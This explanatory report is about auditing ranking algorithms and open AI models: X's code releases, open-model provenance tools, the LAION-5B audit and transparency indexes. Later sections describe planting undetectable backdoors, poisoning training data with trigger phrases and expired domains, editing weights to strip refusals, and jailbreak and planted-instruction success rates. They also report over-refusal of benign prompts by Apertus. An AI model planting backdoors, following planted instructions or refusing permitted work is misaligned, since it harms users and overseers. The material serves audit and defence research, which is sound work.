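The release lacked the trained models, many settings, the data, and much of the code for catching abuse. Fortune (2023) noted that undefined machine-learning models seemed to do much of the important work. Researchers also needed access to Twitter's data, and at about the same time Twitter raised the price of that access to about $500,000 a year. CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from Messing's research centre at New York University, considered the two moves together and called the release transparency theater. Musk had also promised regular updates, but they never came, according to Hutchinson's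 *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026).

### A new system without its model

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which ordinary posts and advertisements users see. X released the code for the new feed ten days later. PPC Land found no documentation of how the system ranks advertisements, no trained model, no training data and no example that outsiders could run. The release also lacked the signal weights, which X said it had excluded "for security reasons", Engadget reported.

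John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that releases like this offer "a pretense that they're being transparent" and imply that somebody could use them for auditing or oversight, which he thinks is not really possible. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model that the code runs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data because it could be a source of bias.

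The change of design made the missing model matter more. Both the 2023 system and the new one score posts using predicted probabilities that the user will react, but the older system also relied heavily on counts of early reactions. Lazzaroni slightly overstated the difference by describing the 2023 system as adding up actual likes and replies. X says it has since removed every hand-engineered feature and most fixed rules. Thickstun thinks this has hidden many decisions even from X's own engineers. Wiedemann concluded that a preference a programmer would once have had to write down may now exist only in the trained model, where auditors reading the code will not find it.

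Musk defended the publication by saying that people could at least watch X struggle to improve an algorithm he called "dumb". He had also promised a new release every four weeks, but the next substantial one came on May 15, almost four months later. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted more than 18,000 added lines. The release included a single program that let outsiders run the process from fetching posts to ranking them. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) also lists new components for advertisements and analysing the content of posts.

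### The August release

On August 13, X published a version of the code that was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes. It now included the signal weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that trains and serves Phoenix.

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
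|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Partial | Main structure, not runnable | Much fuller, with training code |
| Trained model | No | No | A small demonstration model |
| Signal weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filters | Some rules | Basic filters | Most rule families, with some rules, cutoffs and prompts missing |
| Training data | No | No | Synthetic examples only |

X justified publishing the code by arguing that people should be able to find out for themselves whether X limits their reach and whether the system is fair. Social Media Today reports that Coleman suggested users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask it what affects their posts. Coleman also told TechCrunch that X would consider changes submitted by outsiders.

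When X published the code, it also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where selected users can download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility over the past month. For someone who suspects a hidden restriction, this is probably more useful than the several hundred thousand lines of code, which list the labels that exist but don't show which ones were applied to that person's posts. The user still has to trust X to report those labels accurately.

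The published filters explain why authors commonly see their posts still up and getting reactions from regular readers, but no longer reaching new ones. A post with certain spam or safety labels stays visible to the author's followers but disappears from recommendations to strangers. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the August code, describes this mechanism and lists the signal weights.

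### Working out a score

Suppose Phoenix is evaluating a post for a user who does not follow its author. The signal weights below are the published ones Antipov gives. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the example ignores all other actions.

| Action | Published signal weight | Invented probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
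| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Open the post | 0.4 | 10% | 0.040 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 |

The contributions add up to 0.125. Scores for posts from accounts the user does not follow are multiplied by 0.75, which reduces this one to about 0.094. If the author has other posts in the same batch, a further multiplier lowers the scores of the later ones, though never to less than a quarter of their value. Another component then rearranges the list so neighbouring posts are less alike. Some posts by authors with few followers get a boost intended to place them around the fifteenth or sixteenth position.

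Soon after the release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report, 234, divided by the weight for a like, 0.5, is 468. The next day, X explained that the system multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have already taken it. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

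X also says in code comments that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the user who filed it, and counts only if that user saw the post in the home feed. A group that gets a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect. Outsiders can now confirm that X has written such a rule and argue with it, but they cannot check how well it works against a determined group.

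The example also shows how much the score depends on the secret part of the system. If Phoenix predicted a 0.05% chance of a report instead of 0.005%, the total before the multiplier would fall from 0.125 to 0.020, and the post would probably lose its place to others. Every signal weight in the calculation is public, but only X has the model that makes this prediction.

Outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as Coleman told TechCrunch, but with a much smaller model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code, found a demonstration version of Phoenix with only a few layers. X's documentation states that the live model is wider and has more layers, without giving its size. Someone could use the small version to test whether the software runs as described, but its predictions for a real post might differ considerably from the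 live model's.

### What X held back to prevent gaming

X's main argument for withholding parts of the system is that people would exploit them. One example is the code for detecting coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads a thread and flags replies as suspicious, and several fixed checks can overrule it. If they don't, the software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label. The repository contains all of this except the language model's prompts, which X left out "to reduce gameability", according to a note in the code.

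The worry is reasonable, because a spammer with the exact prompt could rewrite a message until the same kind of model let it through. Messing raised a similar concern in 2023, when the code included the names of some spam scores, which might have given scammers hints.

But X did not apply the principle consistently. The August code shows that the detector ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which is useful information for a spammer. It also skips accounts with a high internal reputation score and accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. Onyx Digital Intelligence regards these as policy decisions and notes that X's announcement did not mention them. They are the best example of what the August release let outsiders check, because someone reading the code can find in an afternoon that the spam filter exempts government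 accounts, which outside testers might take a long time to discover.

The signal weights also complicate the security argument. Twitter published such weights in 2023. X withheld its weights in January 2026, citing security, but published them seven months later. Either the danger was small or X decided that openness was worth the risk.

Besides the prompts, X's August release left out the live model's weights, the advertising auction, some rule files, and the code that assembles a user's history, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code. X also replaced several severity cutoffs with the number 9.99, so a reader can see that a rule limits posts above a certain severity, but not how severe a post has to be.

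These gaps are serious for an auditor, who would want to read the prompt and know the cutoffs if they suspected that the spam filter was harder on one political side. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, European platform rules did not require X to publish the prompts. On that reading, the release fell short of X's own promises, not those rules.

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, has defended withholding the live weights. Musk's company SpaceXAI had invited Tang to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) writes that publishing the live weights alone could lead to fraud-related risks. Tang does not specify the risks, but a scammer with the live model could presumably test thousands of versions of a post in private and publish the one the model scored highest.

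### Studying the feed without the code

Researchers can also study how the feed affects its users, but this requires observing people and posts. Five days after the August release, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported a Stanford-led study which found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills users' feeds accordingly. The study is probably the one described in a short paper by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, which traces the mismatch between the feed and people's values to conflicts within engagement.

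No version of the code could have established this, but the published weights suggest how it might happen. A predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and Antipov's list of predicted actions has no separate entry for an angry reply. If a post is likely to make a user furious enough to reply, the predicted reply raises its score. The large negative weights lower the score only when the model predicts that the user will mute, block or report somebody, or tap "Not interested", and many people argue with a post without doing any of these.

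Wiedemann had made a similar argument in January, based only on the design. He expected a model trained on likes, replies and reposts to learn that anger holds people's attention, and to favour populist and right-wing accounts because they provoke so much anger. The Stanford finding supports only the prediction about anger. Outsiders could not check the political prediction from the code, because X had published neither the trained model nor its data.

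A researcher who finds too much outrage in a feed cannot easily tell from observation alone whether it comes from the signal weights, the model's predictions, the filters or what people post. X can test this at any time by changing one setting for some users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's, but outsiders have to build a simulation. Lazzaroni, who built one, says the January release lacked the information needed to reproduce the feed. Researchers can use the code to identify settings that might be responsible, and behavioural studies to check whether there is an effect to explain.

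Messing similarly concluded in 2023 that even with the complete code, models and data, researchers would probably still have to test the system's behaviour, because it is in effect a different system for every user.

### The promised check

All of this assumes that X runs the code it published. Hutchinson reported that on July 15, 2026, Musk promised to open the entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. He also said X would invite third parties to confirm that the running system used the published code. On July 25, he again promised an outside audit, this time for August. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), noted that X had not named the auditors or explained the procedure.

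The August release covered only the feed, not the entire codebase. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the outside check had happened, as no auditor had come forward and no findings had appeared.

Pensler's *Auf GitHub* repeats TechCrunch's report that unnamed academics looked at the ranking code before publication. Neither this early look nor Tang's involvement was a check of the running system. Two weeks after the release, Tang wrote that even publishing the running weights would not establish which system X had released.

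Engadget reported that the January code filtered out posts more than a day old, whereas Antipov gives a limit of 48 hours for the August code. X may have changed the rule between the two releases, or the live system may have used a different limit all along, and nobody outside the company can tell which limit applied on a given day.

Comparing the published code with X's internal version would not settle the question, because X says they differ. X described the January version as representative of its internal model except for certain "scaling optimizations", and the August documentation describes a larger live model. A reviewer would have to inspect the unpublished weights, prompts and cutoffs as well, confirm that the servers use them, and repeat these checks when X changes the system. Technical methods can automate some of this without making the secret parts public, but X has not announced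 plans to use any.

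## What can outsiders check when the weights, data and training code are all public?

X kept its trained model and data secret even after publishing most of the code around them. Developers of fully open models publish both. Outsiders have traced individual answers and faults in these models to particular training documents, which they cannot do for ChatGPT or Claude.

### The most open models in 2026

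The institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model from partway through training), according to a team member in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), ranks the larger version as the best fully open base model of its size, within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and programming. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 added a family of much smaller models for researchers with modest hardware. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 checkpoints for this family.

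The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL develop Apertus, the other main family, with the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5, which also accepts images and audio, appeared in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. The table gives the size of each release. A token is a word or a piece of one. In Apertus 1.5, it can also be a piece of an image or sound.

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 | Olmicro |
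|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Parameters | 7 and 32 billion | 8 and 70 billion | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Training data | About 6 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens for version 1.0, then about 4 trillion more (8B) or 2 trillion more (70B) | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion tokens |
| Processors | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia GH200 | Nvidia B300 |

According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the Swiss project publishes its weights and code, a checkpoint from each stage of training, a list of every dataset with its version and licence, and a charter of the values the model should follow. A website owner who has told crawlers to stay away can therefore check whether Apertus trained on the site anyway. The team says it removes such pages even from older crawls. It could not apply these requests to some image collections, which record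 only where an image was hosted, and it notes this in its records.

The bottom of the stack remains closed because all three families depend on Nvidia processors. Outsiders can read nearly everything the Swiss team behind Apertus wrote, but they cannot inspect the machine that ran it. The team trained in software containers based on Nvidia's, and the supercomputing centre upgraded the GPU driver during the project.

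The Apertus team used other models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6, to write some of the worked reasoning that Apertus learned from. Outsiders can read that text, but they can't check what those models were trained on because their developers keep that data secret. The Apertus team also withholds the criteria for its manual tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, because the criteria could help someone with bad intentions.

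Findings about fully open models may not apply to the systems most people use. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

### Linking an answer to its training text

Ai2's tool OLMoTrace highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. The first version searched 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

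The search uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions to one takes about 42 steps.

When a user asks for the sources of an answer, the tool works as follows:

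1. It looks up the text that starts at each token of the answer. The entries next to the point where the lookup lands share the longest opening with that text, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that token. The tool drops matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence, or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure how unusual a match is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Four words that each make up 2% of the data give 0.02⁴, or about 1.6 in ten million. Four words that each make up 0.001% give a number a trillion times smaller or less, so the tool would keep the second phrase first.
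3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the whole conversation, and marks the closest ones most strongly.

This took about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. In one of the developers' examples, a line of the model's working on a counting problem appeared word for word in the training data. That is useful to know for anyone using the model's maths scores as evidence that it can reason.

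OLMoTrace misses paraphrases, and its developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages. Estimating a document's influence requires other methods, which need both the weights and the data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) used the model's gradients to estimate how strongly each training document affected the answers of the smaller Olmo 3. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on quite different parts of the data. Literature mattered for social reasoning, for instance. Making the model forget influential literary documents lowered its score on a social-reasoning test more than making it forget randomly chosen documents did. Riedl calls this partial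 confirmation that the estimates reflect real causes.

### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in public training data was child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the images linked from LAION-5B. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in March 2022. It contained about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and the web address of an image, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the discovery in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

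Thiel could not download the images to check them, because possessing such material is a crime. LAION had published a score for each entry estimating how likely the image was to be unsafe, so Thiel started with the highest-scoring entries. He submitted their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse images. It uses perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that, unlike ordinary hashes, stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture.

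This could find only images that the authorities already knew about. To find others, Thiel used the numerical descriptions of image content that came with the dataset to search for entries similar to the confirmed ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then checked candidates. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had died by 2023 and the search covered only part of the dataset.

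LAION took the dataset offline the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. That month the company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION data, which people had used to make explicit pictures. Runway called this a planned retirement of old research models. These withdrawals did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

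Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, cites LAION-5B as an example of openness that enables oversight. That seems right, because outsiders could not have searched a company's private collection this way. But the dataset, including its links to illegal images, had been public for 21 months before the audit. The audit also depended on a confidential database of fingerprints, so public data was not enough on its own.

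### From a fault to the examples behind it

After a language model has learned from general text, developers often give it preference training. They show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Ai2 publishes both answers in every pair it used for Olmo 3, in a dataset called Dolci, along with checkpoints from before and after preference training.

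Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Olmo's public weights, data and training code in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). The researchers found that preference training had made Olmo worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. According to Ai2, the model became more willing to give dangerous instructions when a user presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. The researchers traced part of the change to pairs of training answers in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They could then change the data and measure whether the model resisted jailbreaks better while keeping its other improvements.

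The same search found a cluster of fan-fiction prompts about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Training had made Olmo more willing to write such stories. This change is harmless, but an auditor working from a list of test questions would probably not have checked for it.

Earlier work on Olmo 2 gives a better idea of how much of a fault such tracing can explain. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a model that had learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests. Researchers trained a probe to flag the preference pairs responsible. Retraining the model without those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Retraining with their labels swapped reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many pairs had been labelled the wrong way round.

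Other researchers have had less success. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar experiment on 25,000 examples of general instruction data for Olmo. The researchers removed the most suspicious examples for each unwanted behaviour, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random. One possible reason is that Goodfire's examples openly rewarded the bad behaviour, and faults don't always have such a visible source. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), training Qwen3-14B on ordinary instructions with no safety-related content raised its rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%.

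Outsiders can use checkpoints to narrow down when a fault arose, even if nobody knows which examples caused it. Apertus 1.5 refuses too many requests that merely sound dangerous. Xu and colleagues tested the 8B model on a set of difficult but mostly innocent prompts. It refused 3.6% of them after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% after the final stage, with most of the rise during preference training. Because the model from each stage is public, anyone can repeat the measurement.

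The team could not trace another fault to its source. Apertus 1.5 sometimes names some other company as its developer, especially in less common languages, which version 1.0 did not do. The team checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would teach the model another developer's identity. They suspect text written by other models, because recent experiments have shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from that model's output, even after researchers remove every mention of those traits. If they are right, an auditor could read the responsible documents and see nothing wrong with them.

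### What the weights allow on their own

Most downloadable models come without their data, but outsiders can still test them at length.

For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran them on its own servers. DeepSeek therefore could not watch the tests, change a model partway through, or substitute a better-behaved one. In simulated tasks, agents based on the model R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives in the DeepSeek models'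 answers as in the American models' answers.

Some of these comparisons may be uneven because people can reach closed American models only through the companies' own interfaces, which may have filters that downloaded weights lack. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies doing well. But other researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and run their own tests, which they could not do if DeepSeek had shown the models to CAISI in confidence.

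With only the weights, CAISI could not tell whether DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to have a political slant or the model had learned it from censored Chinese websites. CAISI's tests also did not cover DeepSeek's own app, where the company can add further filters.

CAISI mostly sent prompts and read answers, as a customer might. Access to the weights also allows more intrusive tests. For example, an auditor can compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern that accompanies a refusal. The auditor can then edit the weights so that the pattern no longer occurs, and the model will answer most of the requests it used to refuse. Xu and colleagues edited every Apertus candidate this way before release and gave the edited versions to outside evaluators. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, so the evaluators needed to know what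 the model could do without them.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that in some cases even extensive testing by an auditor who has the weights will not expose a backdoor hidden in them.

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the contractor wants to sell approvals on the side. The contractor could use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. They would add a component that treats the insignificant digits of an application, such as the cents in each amount, as a signature on the rest. The model approves the loan if the signature is valid, and otherwise makes the same decision it would without the component. Finding an input on which the component changes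 the decision would require forging a signature, so even prolonged testing would almost certainly not reveal it.

Someone who read the weights might notice the extra component. The paper's second construction leaves nothing to notice. It applies to a simple kind of model that first computes many random features of its input and then learns how much importance to give each one. Each feature has the form

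cos(2π(w·x + b)),

where x is the application written as a list of numbers, and w and b are random. An honest contractor draws every w from a bell curve. A dishonest one picks a secret direction s and draws each w so that w·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The model's score is a weighted sum of these features, so the score changes sign as well, and a refusal becomes an approval.

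The doctored numbers look like ordinary random draws to anyone who does not know s. Telling the two apart requires solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that newer encryption methods rely on. The proof holds even if the auditor has the complete model and all the training data. The contractor trained on that data exactly as promised and cheated only in choosing the random numbers.

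The theorem assumes that those cryptographic problems really are hard and that the auditor has ordinary computing power. The full proof covers random-feature models, and the paper sketches a similar result for a small neural network under a different assumption, but neither is anything like a modern chatbot. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to neural networks in general and to language models. Its construction assumes that developers routinely scramble their models' code before handing them over, which the makers of open models do not do. Nobody has shown that someone has used such a backdoor in a real product. Still, the theorem means that an auditor who inspects the weights and finds no backdoor cannot conclude that there is none.

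One defence is to prevent the contractor from choosing the random numbers. The bank can supply them, or both parties can derive them from a public source, but the bank must then verify that the training used them.

Another method, from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), removes backdoors without finding them. It relies on knowing something about the right answers. Suppose the correct score is close to a simple weighted sum of the inputs. For such a function f, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To score a suspicious application x, the bank picks a large random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second score from the first. The contractor's trigger is extremely unlikely to appear in either input, so the bank gets roughly the correct score. It can repeat this with other values of r to reduce errors. The method also works for some other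 regular functions, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, because the right answer to a request for legal advice has no such structure.

### A few hundred documents among billions

An attacker outside the developer can put text on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

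The attack worked on every size of model with 250 such documents, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it was unreliable with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Producing gibberish is a mild fault, and the researchers did not establish whether more dangerous behaviour, or much larger models, would need more documents. Still, the results contradict the common assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would get harder as datasets grew.

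An auditor can't practically find 250 documents by reading the data. Version 1.0 of Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 375,000 years to read them. Assuming a price of five cents per million tokens, a small language model could process all the data for about $750,000, which a government could afford, but the auditor would still have to tell the model what to look for. With an index like OLMoTrace's, an auditor can find a known trigger in moments, but the attacker chose the trigger and has no reason to share it.

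Publishing the data can even help the attacker. LAION's datasets contained links to images, and some of the linked domains had expired. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that for $60 someone could have bought enough expired domains to replace 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Everyone who downloaded the images afterwards would have received the replacements. Checking downloads against published hashes of the original images would expose such a swap, but it would also reject images that a website had merely resized.

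### Repeating the training

An outsider could in principle retrain the model and check whether the result matches. The developers publish enough about their hardware to estimate what this would cost. Olmicro's smallest model took about a day on eight processors, and its largest took about a week on 128. The training logs for Apertus 1.5 list the hours. For Apertus 1.0, Xu and colleagues estimate that training used about 5 gigawatt-hours and assume that each processor draws 560 watts, which gives about 8.9 million processor-hours (5,000,000,000 ÷ 560). The rental prices below, $5 an hour for the newer B300 and $2.50 for the GH200, are assumptions.

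| Training run | Processor-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining only | 190 | $1,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 21,500 | $110,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, three main stages, starting from version 1.0 | 225,000 | $560,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, the same stages | 1.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Apertus 1.0, pretraining from scratch | 8.9 million | $22 million |

These figures leave out later training, testing and failed attempts. The Apertus team discarded its first run of the 8B model, partly because a script had silently left out the high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. The files were in different people's directories, and no single list covered them all. The whole project had an allocation of 9 million processor-hours for version 1.5. A university could therefore repeat the small Olmicro runs, but repeating Apertus would require a national laboratory or a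 large grant.

The second model would also differ from the first. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and thousands of processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. These small differences grow over trillions of tokens. Scheduling and failures also split the main stages of the 70B Apertus run into 101 separate segments. Some of its image data has to come from the original web addresses, where pictures may have changed or disappeared.

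Comparing hashes of the two sets of weights is therefore useless, so an auditor has to compare the models' behaviour. If the new model behaves very differently, the published recipe is probably wrong or incomplete. If it behaves the same, that is good evidence for the recipe in general, but the comparison would miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. It would also miss the effects of a poisoned document in the public data, because the document would poison both models.

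Repeating only parts of the training run takes less compute than repeating all of it. The auditor starts from one published checkpoint, trains to the next, and checks that the result is close to the published one. Suppose a run has 340 segments and the developer tampered with 10 of them. An auditor who repeats 17 at random, or 5% of the work, has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 10. Raising that chance to 95% requires repeating about a quarter of the run. The auditor must also allow for rounding differences, and a careful developer might keep the tampering within that allowance.

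An auditor can faithfully repeat a stretch of training only if the checkpoint it starts from is complete. To continue exactly where it stopped, training software needs its running averages of recent adjustments, called the optimizer state. Leaving these out shrinks each checkpoint of the 70B Apertus model by about 90%, from 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes. To save space, the Apertus team kept the optimizer state only at the boundaries between training phases, so an auditor cannot faithfully repeat a short stretch from the middle of a phase.

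## Are open releases good enough to audit?

Most models that developers call open come with much less than Olmo and Apertus do. Critics complain that these models are badly labelled and documented, unsafe to download, and weaker than the closed models people worry about most. Much of this is true, but openness causes only some of these faults.

### Misleading labels

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, is typical. Its licence is one of the most permissive in use, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about the data for any stage of training. Mistral says it keeps the datasets and training logic behind its "Open-Source models"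 proprietary.

Some licences also restrict who may use the model. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reported that Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes European companies and individuals. An auditor in Paris would therefore seem to need Meta's permission to install the model.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index to check such labels. They include a system if its maker calls it open, and grade it as open, partial or closed on 14 points, with a link to the evidence for each grade. The European Open Source AI Index's *main-database* sets out the criteria:

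- **Availability (5 points):** the training data and weights of both the base model and the finished one, and the training code
- **Documentation (6 points):** explanations of the code and hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet about the data
- **Access (3 points):** a packaged release, an interface for sending queries, and the licences

Training data counts as open only if outsiders can inspect all its sources. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who introduced the index, argue that a system can be open in some respects and closed in others, so a single label is uninformative.

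On August 27, 2026, the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems, with the Chinese model YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo at the top. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, was last. Proton had called it open source, but the index's team found nothing open about it. The index gives each system one of three grades on each of 14 points, which is too coarse for a difference of a few places to mean much. The points are also not equally useful to an auditor, who would usually rather have the training data than a peer-reviewed paper.

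The other main index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers on what they tell the public. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Publishing the weights earns only one point of the 100. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

The five companies with an open-weight flagship model averaged 50 points, and the eight with a closed one averaged about 35. But two companies account for the open group's lead. The median score was 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones. The table compares the five open developers' results in both indexes.

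| Developer | Transparency score, out of 100 | Points for describing or sharing training data, out of 5 | Place in the European index, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 71 (Granite) |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 0 | 87 (Jamba) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 66 (R1) |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 86 (Llama 4) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 118 (Qwen) |

IBM has the highest transparency score on record but ranks in the middle of the European index. The two teams assessed different versions of Granite and used different criteria. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. Wan and colleagues award a point for that access, whereas the Radboud team checks whether the data is open for public inspection. An auditor with access from IBM could therefore learn much more about Granite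 than its European ranking suggests.

Closed developers sometimes disclose more about safety than open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three of the five points for disclosures about risk, while DeepSeek and Meta each earned one and Alibaba earned none. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and none of the 13 developers disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

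These scores are somewhat unfair to the open developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources, and companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Some indicators concern how people use a model, which a developer cannot easily observe once anyone can run a copy. Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* made this point about the 2024 edition. Outsiders can also obtain some of the missing information about risks by testing the weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models.

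More accurate labels would fix the labelling problem, which openness does not cause. Governments have started to work on better labels. The forum discussion *Open source in the AI age* notes that the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in May 2026.

### Missing documentation

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. Developers are supposed to add a model card, a page that explains what the model is for, how it was trained and tested, and where it fails. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for about nine in ten downloads. Most cards described the training, but limitations and evaluation, the sections an auditor would probably read first, each appeared in fewer than a fifth of cards.

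Many uploads also lack a licence. Without one, copyright law generally does not let an auditor copy or modify the model. Even clear licences can get lost when people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) compared the licences of models with those of the applications that use them. In 35.5% of cases, developers had dropped the model's restrictions and applied a more permissive licence.

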